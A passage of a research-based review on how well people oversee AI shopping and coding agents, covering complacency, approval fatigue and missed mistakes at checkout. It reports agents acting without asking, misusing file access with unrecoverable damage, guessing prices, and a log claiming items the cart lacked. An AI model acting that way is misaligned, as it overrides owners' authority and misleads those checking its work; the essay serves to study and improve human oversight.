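People making videos were the most likely to leave, and their screen showed little more than a spinner until the clip was ready. The web tools showed participants code and a running account of the agent's work. A phone agent in the background is more like the video tool, unless its owner opens the live view.

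The first prediction may therefore be wrong about busy owners. It implies that they forget the agent, but many would probably glance at the phone now and then to see if it had finished. Such a glance reveals that an agent has stopped, but not that it is adding the wrong milk. Pu and colleagues didn't count missed mistakes, so their study doesn't show how well divided monitoring works. Its participants also use agents for a living and were being observed.

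Other people do expect to stop following what the agent is doing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants imagined doing other things while an agent operated their computer. One said that "you sometimes disassociate yourself" while such tools work, and another found it hard to go back to the work after not checking it immediately.

### From the laboratory to the phone

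The evidence supports the first prediction for mistakes that an agent makes while its owner is doing something else. The evidence for the effect of being busy comes mainly from one old experiment, though Parasuraman and Manzey's review also supports it. The same experiment is the main evidence for the effect of steadiness, and *Looks Fine to Me* adds some support. We can't tell from these studies how many mistakes phone owners would miss, because using a phone differs from the laboratory tasks in several ways.

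A background agent is harder to watch than the gauges, which were on the same screen as the joystick task and could be checked at a glance. A phone owner has to leave the email they are writing and open the live view. If people often failed to look at gauges a few inches away, they will probably look at a hidden screen even less.

A phone task is also shorter than the gauge experiment. That experiment found no reliable difference in the first 10 minutes, and a lunch order takes less time than that. But the owner gains experience over many orders and may become more complacent with it. Tiredness from long watching can't fully explain the gauge results, since people with changing automation watched for just as long and did well. So 20 good lunch orders over two months could plausibly have an effect like an hour with steady automation, though no study here tested this.

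A good phone agent would also make mistakes less often. In Sidekick, as with the better automation in the gauge experiment, one item in eight was wrong. An owner whose agent gets one order in 100 wrong would have fewer reminders that it can fail. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also be a problem with automation that is between 99 and 100 percent reliable, but its experiments didn't include any.

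None of the participants stood to lose their own money. A real payment might make people more careful, and the Sidekick pilots suggest that mistakes with worse consequences do, up to a point. On the other hand, people in a laboratory know that someone is studying how they work with the machine. They may be less careful at home, where nobody is watching and the agent usually gets dinner right.

The biggest difference is that Google's agent leaves the final payment step to the owner. A missed fault on the gauges disappeared after 10 seconds, but the owner can still catch a mistake at the checkout page. The prediction therefore applies most directly to agents that pay on their own, such as Doubao with password-free taxi payments. With Google's agent, an owner who puts the email aside and reads the page is in much the same position as the participants who only had to watch the gauges, and they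 did well. An owner who is still thinking about the email when tapping the payment button is as busy as before.

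## Do people trust an agent less when its action cannot be undone?

People say they are warier of an irreversible action than of the steps leading up to it, both in surveys and in ratings they give just after using an agent. There is weaker evidence that they act on this wariness. If they do, an owner who knew that a payment was final might put an email aside and read the checkout page.

### Twenty students and an email to a professor

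Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to do five everyday tasks using OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, browse the web and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. Each session lasted about 45 minutes and used made-up documents and a test email account.

The agent first looked for a tuition deadline in a folder of documents. It then drafted and sent an email asking a professor for clarification, compared three internship offers, planned a two-day schedule, and worked out which version of an assignment to submit and whether anything was missing. After each task, students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven scales. The table shows the average ratings on three of them.

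| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

People wanted to approve the agent's action significantly more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule.

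The researchers designed the submission check as the highest-stakes task, because a student who hands in the wrong version could lose marks. But students were about as relaxed about it as they were about finding a deadline. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people withdraw their trust. In the submission check, the agent only gave an answer, which the student could verify before handing anything in, whereas in the email task the agent had already sent the email.

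### Regret without a mistake

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction delegation regret, which means regretting that the agent did something the user would not have authorized, even if the agent did it well. They distinguish it from automation surprise, in which a pilot, for example, doesn't understand what the autopilot has just done. The students understood that the agent had sent the email, and most thought the email was adequate or good. But all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent it without a check, and 18 wanted a preview.

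One student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail" to keep the agent from taking final actions before a person had reviewed them, because there might have been something to add or leave out. The student apparently meant "get it ready and show me". A phone owner who says "order dinner" may mean something similar, although a bank would probably treat a payment made on that instruction as authorized.

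The same reaction appeared in a weaker form in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file without telling them. Some of the discomfort came from the agent acting on its own, since the students were uncomfortable even though they could delete the file.

### What else set the email apart

The email was the only action the agent took that students couldn't undo and the only one that reached another person. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these mattered. They also list the submission check as irreversible, although the agent didn't submit anything. The two tasks therefore differ mostly in whether the agent acts or advises. Students may have shown little wish for approval in the submission check because there was nothing to approve.

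The researchers name other limitations. Every student did the tasks in the same order, so practice or novelty could have affected the ratings. This version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them to the students first, and the students were partly reacting to that design. The sample was also small and unusual, with twenty computing students from one university, though Pochampally and colleagues suspect that less technical people would be even more cautious.

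Students also thought the agent did worse on the email than on anything else, which could account for much of the drop in trust. The low success rating seems less likely to explain why the rating for wanting approval was about two points higher, since the schedule had the next lowest success rating but one of the lower ratings for wanting approval.

Unlike a wrong sandwich order, a badly worded email may affect what a professor thinks of a student. An experiment could separate this explanation from irreversibility by having the agent send the same email for every participant but letting only half of them recall it within an hour. If irreversibility matters, those who can recall the email should mind less. The result would be useful for payments, which are often hard to reverse but rarely embarrassing.

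### Nine percent would let an agent buy by itself

In surveys, most people say they would stop an agent at payment. The consulting firm Accenture surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries online in January 2026. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), citing a news report on the survey, states that 74 percent would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase without them. Accenture's own report, *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), gives the second figure as 9 percent.

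The 74 percent would have an agent carry out specific instructions, such as negotiating a deal, resolving a complaint, renewing a subscription or reordering a product. On another question, only 32 percent would accept an agent that chooses what to buy within limits such as a budget, with the person then checking the choice and approving the payment. The 9 percent would let the agent both choose and pay within set limits.

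The drop from 74 to 9 percent is often the headline, but it mixes two differences. The 74 percent were limiting the agent to carrying out orders, and Accenture attaches the condition that it "acts strictly on instruction". They were not limiting it to reversible steps, since renewing a subscription and reordering detergent already cost money. The drop from 32 to 9 percent is more informative about payment, because in both cases the agent chooses within limits and the main difference is whether the person approves the purchase.

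The amount at risk doesn't seem to explain which purchases people would let an agent make on its own. Recurring services such as insurance, phone contracts and utilities had the highest share of people open to autonomous purchasing, at 12.5 percent. The shares for the other four kinds of purchase, including groceries and snacks, ranged from 7.0 to 8.6 percent, even though the wrong snack can cost far less than the wrong insurance policy. Wright and colleagues think people hand over whatever feels like a chore and keep the choices that mean something to them. One interviewee in Hong Kong would let an agent handle plane tickets but wanted to choose the seat and hotel room personally.

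Accenture advises companies on selling through AI agents, so it has an interest in finding that consumers are ready for them. Its report opens with the claim that 74 percent of people would trust an AI agent over their best friend to buy something for them. That is hard to reconcile with the 9 percent who would let an agent buy on its own, so the answers probably depend heavily on how the question is worded.

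A smaller survey gives less clear evidence. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking about 45 everyday tasks. They describe a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work while the person stays involved or has the final say. But respondents explicitly asked to review, approve or decide in only 8.8 percent of the written answers. People were also more willing to delegate communication and travel than most other things, although a letter can't be taken back once sent and many bookings are non-refundable. The survey didn't vary whether actions could be undone, and some respondents may have been thinking of drafting a message rather than sending it.

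### Where shoppers draw the line

Shimizu and colleagues varied reversibility while keeping the product and the request the same. They asked 15 people to play a shopper with a given history and budget and to judge purchases of clothes and hotel rooms. For each purchase, the raters chose how far the agent could go on its own: not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically.

The researchers started with a case in which everything was favorable. The item suited the shopper's taste, and the product information settled the shopper's usual worry, such as whether shoes would be wide enough. The price was normal, there was no rush, and the shopper could return the item within 30 days for about $8 in postage. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. In one version, the item was a final sale. In others, that information was missing or the price was suspiciously low.

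Even in the favorable case, people did not let the agent buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgments. In 33 of those, they asked the agent to confirm first, and in only four did they refuse the purchase.

The raters' answers shifted sharply with each of the main changes, including making the sale final. The raters agreed with each other only slightly better than chance overall, but they agreed most about reversibility and least about price and taste. This is the best evidence so far that people care about reversibility itself, because the other details stayed the same.

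The raters also allowed an agent to buy automatically in 50 percent of judgments about hotels but only 25 percent of those about clothes, although a hotel stay usually costs more than a hoodie. None of them was spending real money. Two of the 15 raters were or later became members of the research team, but removing their answers didn't change the main results.

### Asking first, then saying yes

People who insist that an agent ask before acting may still approve almost any request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, including a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested.

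One group of 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. For spending money, 31 chose "ask". The agent later asked those 31 people to approve $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass, neither of which was part of the task. Nineteen people approved each purchase.

In a survey, these people would have appeared cautious, because most of them wanted control over spending. Yet most then used that control to approve purchases they hadn't requested. Approving wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some travelers would welcome insurance and the money was imaginary. But their rules poorly predicted what they later let the agent buy.

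Another group of 34 set no rules and decided on each action as it came up. Twelve approved the insurance and 11 approved the pass, so this group was stricter. Twelve let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, so people showed no special caution about the one step described as permanent.

The action they approved least was a public post saying that the user was traveling, which only seven of the 34 allowed. This fits the email study, where the irreversible step was also the visible one. But 30 of the 34 approved a phone call to the airport, which another person would also notice, so visibility alone doesn't deter people. Unlike a call to confirm a flight, the post has an obvious drawback, because it tells strangers that the owner is away from home.

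### Risk and reliance in earlier experiments

Older research on automation offers little help. Riley, and Dzindolet and colleagues, had little direct evidence for their ideas about risk. Later experiments with other machines have addressed the question more directly.

*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) reports an experiment in which three groups received different information about the risk of an automated car. The information accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in how much people said they trusted the car, and those told that the risk was low trusted it more than a control group did. Perceived risk can therefore change trust before people experience a failure. But the experiment measured trust through ratings, and someone who reports less trust in a car may still let it drive.

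In three experiments in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), people took fewer risks when they worked with automation, and fewer still when the automation did more of the task. They took more risks when the automation was more reliable. Chen and Zhang attribute much of this to people's sense of agency, their feeling of control over what happens, which was weaker at higher levels of automation.

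By analogy, a phone owner who has handed most of a purchase to an agent may feel less in control and so be less willing to take risks. That reluctance might fade as the agent proves reliable. But an owner who wants to take fewer risks won't necessarily rely less on the agent. They could avoid risk by refusing to let the agent pay, or by letting a good agent handle a step they often get wrong.

The Sidekick pilot is still the closest thing to a direct test with AI agents. People became reluctant to use the agent when its errors carried a larger penalty, but that penalty was only a loss of points, and participants could correct every error before the session ended.

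### Users who babysit their agents

People who use agents every day sometimes describe themselves as babysitters. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, take the word from a Reddit user who watched most of what an agent did and found this took several times longer than doing the work alone. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts, mostly about programming, and identified 6,623 reports of agents that did a task in ways their users didn't expect.

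In 276 of these reports, an agent took a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking, while only 81 were about agents that asked when they should have gone ahead. Reddit posts are a poor measure of how often something happens, since people write about what annoys them. But the researchers also had 73 experienced users rate such failures, and these users rated needless questions among the mildest, at 1.93 out of 5 for severity. They rated acting without asking as both serious and hard to notice.

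These users generally expected the kinds of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice. That is a reason for a background agent to stop before it pays, because its owner may have no other chance to catch the error.

Users who had experienced a given failure rated it as less serious than users who only thought it plausible. They were also more willing to delegate again, by almost a full point on a five-point scale. Mittal and colleagues connect this to research on risky choices, which shows that people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience.

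The comparison can't show that experiencing a failure makes people more willing to delegate, because people who gave up on agents after a bad experience would not have joined a study of frequent users. Those who stayed may have experienced milder versions of each failure or found ways to deal with it.

Much of the participants' tolerance may also depend on being able to undo the damage. One participant described discarding all of an agent's changes with a single command after it had changed more than it should, then redoing the work by hand, and rated the failure as only slightly serious. An owner whose phone agent buys the wrong train ticket can't undo the purchase with a single command. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared whether they could undo an action when deciding what to permit.

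### Does greater risk reduce use?

The second prediction was that people would be less willing to let an agent pay than to let it fill a cart, and less willing to let it make a large payment than a small one. What people say supports the first half. Far more of Accenture's respondents would let an agent choose a product than complete the purchase, and most of Yan's rule-setters wanted the agent to ask before spending anything. The students' ratings of the email also fit the prediction, though no money was involved.

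The second half has much weaker support. Shimizu's raters disagreed most about price, and Accenture's respondents were most open to automatic purchases of some fairly expensive services. In Yan's study, the $25 pass was about as popular as the $12 insurance, but both amounts may have been too small for the difference to matter. None of these studies compared a $30 payment with a $600 one.

People's behavior supports the prediction only in part. Risk seems to make people delegate less by keeping the final decision for themselves, but it doesn't seem to make them strict about what they approve. An owner could therefore be too wary to turn on automatic payment and still pay for things they would have rejected after a moment's thought.

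### Does trust spread from harmless steps to payment?

The fourth prediction was that an agent's success with reversible steps would make people more willing to let it pay. The email study offers limited evidence on this because its tasks came in a fixed order. Students had just watched the agent find the deadline, which they rated as a clear success, but they trusted it less with the email a few minutes later. Their trust was back to 3.95 on the next task. Neither the early success nor the unwelcome email seems to have had much effect on trust in the tasks that followed.

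Lee and See would call this high functional specificity. Shimizu and colleagues found something similar in the answers of the one rater who judged all 270 cases. A statistical model trained on the rater's choices about clothes predicted their choices about hotels no better than chance, and vice versa. This is one person's pattern, and perhaps an unusually deliberate one, because the rater was a member of the research team.

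But a single file search is a weak test of the prediction, which was about months of good lunches. In the Accenture survey, 31 percent said that trying low-cost, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomous buying. Their trust would then spread from small payments to larger ones. This would be more reasonable than trusting an agent with money because it is good at finding restaurants, since small payments provide some evidence about how an agent pays.

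A fair test of whether trust carries over from harmless steps to payment would give people different amounts of experience with harmless steps and the same experience with payment. None of these studies did this. The evidence so far counts against trust carrying over within minutes, but gives little indication of whether it does so over months.

### When refusing is sensible

Whether a refusal counts as disuse depends on what the owner refuses to let the agent do. Someone who lets an agent fill the cart but places the order themselves gives up very little of the agent's help. The checking rule shows roughly how good an agent would have to be before placing the order oneself became a waste of time.

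If an agent buys the wrong $60 sweater, the owner can return it for $8 in postage and half an hour of effort, or $18 in total if their time is worth $20 an hour. A 20-second check that catches 80 percent of errors is then worthwhile if the agent gets more than about 1 purchase in 130 wrong. If the sweater is a final sale and useless to the owner, the check is worthwhile if the agent gets more than about 1 in 430 wrong. More caution about a final sale is correct, so the raters who became stricter when returns were impossible were not showing under-trust.

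If the question interrupts something important and takes two minutes of the owner's time, the error rate that justifies asking rises to about 1 in 22 for the returnable sweater and 1 in 72 for the final sale. In that case, an owner who insists on being asked about every returnable purchase by an agent that errs once in 500 wastes more than they save. These figures still assume that the owner looks carefully, which most of the people who approved the lounge pass perhaps did not.

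Few of the people who refused automatic purchasing in surveys could have known their agent's error rate, but the behavior of current AI models gives them some reason for caution. Shimizu and colleagues also tested 16 models on their shopping cases. When told only to buy the best match, the models went ahead with about 40 percent of the clothing purchases for which the product information was missing or contradictory on the point that worried the shopper. They held back on only 17 percent of final sales. When told to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, the most cautious instruction, they almost always held back in both situations. Withholding standing permission to buy therefore protects owners against unwise purchases that a loosely worded request can lead to.

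For the same reason, the students were sensible to want to read the email. Reading a draft takes seconds, and they had rated the agent's work on the email lower than its work on any other task.

The risk of an irreversible mistake is a weaker reason for refusing to let an agent prepare an order, because filling a cart doesn't commit the owner to buying anything. An owner who refuses for that reason alone is probably losing time for no benefit. An agent that needs as much watching as the one the Reddit user described is an exception, because the owner is right to do the job without the agent if supervising it would take longer.

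## When users are asked to review or confirm, do they catch mistakes?

Having the owner approve an agent's purchases protects them only if they catch mistakes when approving. The owner may tap "yes" without reading the request, or may read it and not notice what is wrong.

Both failures lower d, the chance in the checking rule that a check catches an error. If r is the chance that the owner reads the request, and n is the chance that someone who reads it notices the error, then

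d = r × n.

An owner who reads half of all checkout pages and notices 80 percent of the errors on those pages catches 40 percent of all errors, the same share as an owner who reads every page but notices only 40 percent of the errors. Fewer prompts might help the first owner but would do little for the second, who already reads every page.

### Clicking through familiar prompts

People can click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Many of the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* recognized this in themselves. The study combined 18 interviews with a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests, such as requests to run a command or change a file. One interviewee worried about the requests at first, but they were all much alike,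 and "after that, I stopped caring". Another often approved them without much thought when rushing to finish something.

In the survey, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers suspect is an underestimate because people were describing themselves. But 77 percent said they looked harder when the agent asked to write or delete something or gain wider privileges, and 64 percent said they did so when the request was unexpected.

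People did worse in a test of actual behavior. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

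That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although people who had got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. More surprisingly, about 83 percent of testers approved a dangerous command even early on, before the session could have worn them down much. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, not understood the command, or not cared because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. Even so, a catch rate of 14 percent is hard to reconcile with the idea that half of users read carefully.

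### Prompts that users turn off or can't understand

Many users stop the agent from asking for permission. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode without permission prompts. About 62 percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands to the operating system.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. In 158 of the reports the agent had done harm, and the rest described a working attack or a weakness. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

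Problems with user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking first. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. A few reports involved both problems.

A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The agent requested approval for a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The command did what the user wanted, but hardly anyone could have confirmed that at a glance. A short command can be just as hard to check. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain anything. Careful reading wouldn't help much in either case, and people who can't understand approval prompts have little reason to keep reading them.

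Users noticed the harm immediately in 83 percent of the reports that covered when they noticed it, but the agent had already acted. The damage was unrecoverable in 40 percent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether it was recoverable.

The reports can't show how risky it is to turn off approval prompts, because they leave out sessions where nothing went wrong. Automatic approval was a factor in 28 percent of the reports, which is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start with approval prompts off, though the two figures cover different agents and periods. On this evidence alone, automatic approval might be no more dangerous than approving by hand, which would make sense if people barely read what they approve.

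### How quickly people stop seeing a warning

Computer security researchers have for years studied habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something repeated. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people's response to a security warning had dropped by the second showing and kept dropping with each repetition. People who learn to ignore warnings in one program may also ignore similar ones elsewhere, though their attention recovers after some time without seeing warnings.

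In another experiment the same review cites, 53 percent of participants clicked through a security warning on an online banking site and entered their passwords. People will therefore ignore a warning even when money is involved, though the experiment doesn't show that repetition was the reason.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites a field study of more than 25 million browser warnings, in which the warnings kept people away from malicious websites about 75 to 90 percent of the time. The results of a well-known kind of habituation experiment may also be less reliable than they seem. According to *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026), Busse and others repeated one such experiment in 2019 with a financial incentive for participants and could not reproduce the original results. They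 also changed other details, so the incentive may not explain the different outcome.

Several differences could explain why people obey most browser warnings but approve most dangerous commands. A browser warning is fairly rare and fills the window, and obeying it means giving up a page that people can usually do without. A permission prompt holds up work that the user wants done. The action it covers is also nearly always harmless, so, as with the false alarms in the base-rate calculation, people have little reason to expect the next one to be different.

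Payment prompts are much rarer than either. *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits* (2020), which studied how 18 Android users responded to notification-like dialogs, cites a recommendation of 80 repetitions for a response to become automatic. An owner who buys three things a week through an agent would take about six months to reach 80. The habit might take even longer to form, because attention has time to recover in the days between purchases. But the brain-imaging results suggest that attention starts to decline well before a response becomes automatic.

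### Reading the request and still saying yes

Some people do read prompts. In Yan's simulated day, the 34 people who decided on every action spent about 8 seconds on each of 18 prompts. They approved 94 percent of the actions their task required, but only 40 percent of those that went beyond it. People who tapped "yes" without reading would have approved both kinds equally often.

A second group of 44 people had help from an AI model, which let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt but approved 46 percent of the unrequested actions. Having more time for each decision didn't make them stricter. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so this is a weak test of whether fewer prompts help when people face hundreds.

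Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, so researchers need tasks with a right answer to measure how often readers miss mistakes.

### Checks that can't reveal the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who could program in Python each did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but had a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on examples of their own and question the agent for as long as they liked. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39 percent).

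Participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness wasn't the main problem. But in 23 cases they did something generic, such as rerunning an example they had been given or telling the agent to "check" its work. In 40 cases they looked into a specific risk, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five cases they had that evidence but didn't understand what it meant.

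In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a club member's charges but ignored refunds. The code gives the right total for examples without a refund, but a charge followed by an equal refund exposes the defect immediately because the balance should be zero. Participants solved 75 percent of the cases with this defect but only 8 percent of those with another, so how often people catch mistakes depends heavily on the mistake.

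A participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* made a similar error with a food order. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent that operates a web browser to do three tasks at once. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart. Only one of the nine completed attempts went wrong, and that participant had also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The participant read the agent's log, which listed three items as added, and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Users who check an order only by reading the agent's description of it will miss any mistake the description leaves out.

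The other tasks went worse. Five of ten tuna recipe lists were wrong, as were ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the calculations, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and participants noticed in only three. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's own website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

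### Just as confident when wrong

People who miss a mistake often don't suspect that they have. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they missed the defect. In the first half of the session, their average confidence was 4.12 when they missed it and 4.30 when they caught it. The time they spent was a better indicator, at 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it.

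After participants learned halfway through how they had done, they caught 51 percent of defects, up from 28 percent, without checking any more often. They targeted their checks better and understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that people can learn to check well if someone tells them what they missed. A phone owner may never get this feedback when an agent picks a slightly worse product.

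The evidence that a visible failure briefly improves detection comes from a small number of cases. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and that second group had six people.

More information can raise confidence without improving judgment. In the second study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people used different summaries of an agent's work to judge whether its finished answers were right. They recognized 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the steps had looked reasonable.

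The researchers built the list of requirements into a new display and tested it on 12 other people. Each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent. The averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer right answers with the new one. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7.

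The researchers suspect that the new display's green check marks gave people false reassurance, because a check mark appeared beside a requirement even when the agent had mistakenly counted it as met. A shopping agent that wrongly ticks off "two jars of sauce" could reassure its owner in the same way. Still, people found errors faster with the new display.

### Seeing only what the agent picked

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people overseeing an agent on websites designed to mislead. These sites used dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into something they might not otherwise choose, such as a pre-ticked box. Twenty-two people each did 16 tasks, each with one dark pattern, on imitation shopping, social media and video sites. They did eight tasks alone, and for the other eight they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent and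 could let it continue, pause it or skip the rest to show that they disagreed.

The table shows how often people avoided six of the dark patterns. Each figure comes from about 11 people.

| Dark pattern | Working alone | Overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70% | 100% |
| Option ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to share personal information | 25% | 50% |
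| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

People did better when overseeing the agent than when working alone on ten of the 16 patterns, equally well on four and worse on two. They didn't do better by noticing more, since they said they had noticed nothing manipulative 66 percent of the time when overseeing, compared with 59 percent when working alone. Instead, they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Stopping had no consequences for them, whereas a phone owner who stops a dinner order still has to get dinner some other way.

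Some of the credit also belongs to the agent. When Operator worked by itself, it stopped to consult the user about the last five patterns in the table. But stopping didn't help equally with all five. People dealt well with the ticked box, which was in plain sight, and poorly with disguised information and needless registration.

Overseers also tended to look only at what the agent had chosen. One said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the trash bags the agent had picked and realized they might be too small only after going back to the site. 13 of the 22 overseers had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

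The result closest to a payment prompt is more encouraging. Tang and colleagues report that participants almost always examined the agent's actions when it explicitly asked them to, for instance before placing an order. The participants had nothing else to do, so the finding is weak evidence of how people behave when their attention is divided.

### One grocery checkout, three mistakes

Suppose an owner tells an agent to order pasta, two jars of tomato sauce, oat milk and coffee "to my place". The owner expects to pay about $35, including $5 for delivery. Twenty minutes later the phone vibrates and shows a checkout page with a total of $36 and three mistakes.

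| What the page shows | Why it is a mistake | What reveals the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato sauce × 4, $12 | The owner wanted two jars | The original request |
| Deliver to 14 Mill Lane | The owner moved out in June | The owner's own knowledge |
| A ticked box: free delivery for 30 days, then $10 a month | The owner doesn't want a subscription | The small print on the page |

An owner who checks only the total will find nothing wrong. The two extra jars add $6, but the subscription removes the $5 delivery charge, so the total is only $1 higher than expected. Like a test of the billing program that doesn't include a refund, this check can pass even when there is a mistake.

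An order for four jars of sauce doesn't look odd, and it is a mistake only because the owner asked for two. Someone who has forgotten the request, or a partner who picks up the phone, can't tell that it's wrong. An owner who remembers will probably notice. A participant in the dark patterns study who found two of something in the cart would have removed one immediately, having "intended to buy one, not two". But if the owner had asked for "enough sauce for the week", even someone who remembered the request couldn't be sure whether four jars was a mistake.

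A person or program comparing the order with the request line by line would not catch the wrong address. The agent took "my place" to mean the address saved in the shop's app, and nothing in the request contradicts that. The owner can catch the mistake by reading the address, but it is easy to skim past because it was correct for years.

The subscription is the only one of the three that a stranger could find by reading the page, though they wouldn't know whether the owner wanted it. The owner should be suspicious because the request doesn't mention a subscription. But people who compare an order with a shopping list tend to look for missing or incorrect items, so they could miss a ticked box that isn't an item.

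The mistakes also differ in cost. The extra sauce is the easiest to catch by remembering the request, but it is also the least expensive, since it costs $6 and will keep. The wrong address could cost the whole $36 if the new tenants eat the pasta. If the owner forgets about the subscription, it will have cost $60 after six paid months.

A fourth kind of mistake, like missing the better dish further down the menu, would not show on the page. If the owner asked for the cheapest coffee and the agent picked one for $9 without scrolling down to one for $6, the owner could discover the mistake only by checking the shop's listings.

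### Do users ignore frequent prompts?

The third prediction was that users will ignore frequent needless prompts. Evidence from coding agents supports it well. Testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, and many users turned prompts off.

But the number of prompts explains only part of the problem. Most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, and Yan's participants approved many unrequested actions after reading about them. Even if designers removed every needless prompt, some users would still check for mistakes and miss them, like the programmers who studied the code, ran their own tests and missed most of the hidden defects.

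These studies contain little sign of the other reaction the prediction allowed for, in which people tire of the interruptions and go back to doing the job by hand. Users who got tired of prompts mostly kept the agent and gave it more freedom, which is a step towards over-reliance. However, the practitioner study recruited people who use agents, so it would have missed anyone who had given up on them.

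### From coding to shopping

Payment prompts differ from coding prompts in ways that should mostly help the owner. They are rarer, since a programmer may face dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day, while few people shop that often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of permission requests but 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which are rarer and weightier. Rejecting a plan doesn't always mean catching a mistake, since a user may simply prefer another approach, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans, and a full cart is more like a plan than a single command.

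A payment prompt also shows a price, and owners need no training to see that $360 is too much for groceries. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, so knowing the subject helps, and most people know their own groceries well. But the price only helps owners catch mistakes that change it noticeably, and it could distract them from the address.

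Finally, a payment comes at a natural stopping point for the agent. A permission request interrupts unfinished work, so reading it carefully delays that work. By the time the agent reaches the checkout page, it has finished its part, and the owner can usually leave the page until the email is done. But an owner who taps the notification mid-sentence to make it go away is in much the same position as the programmer.

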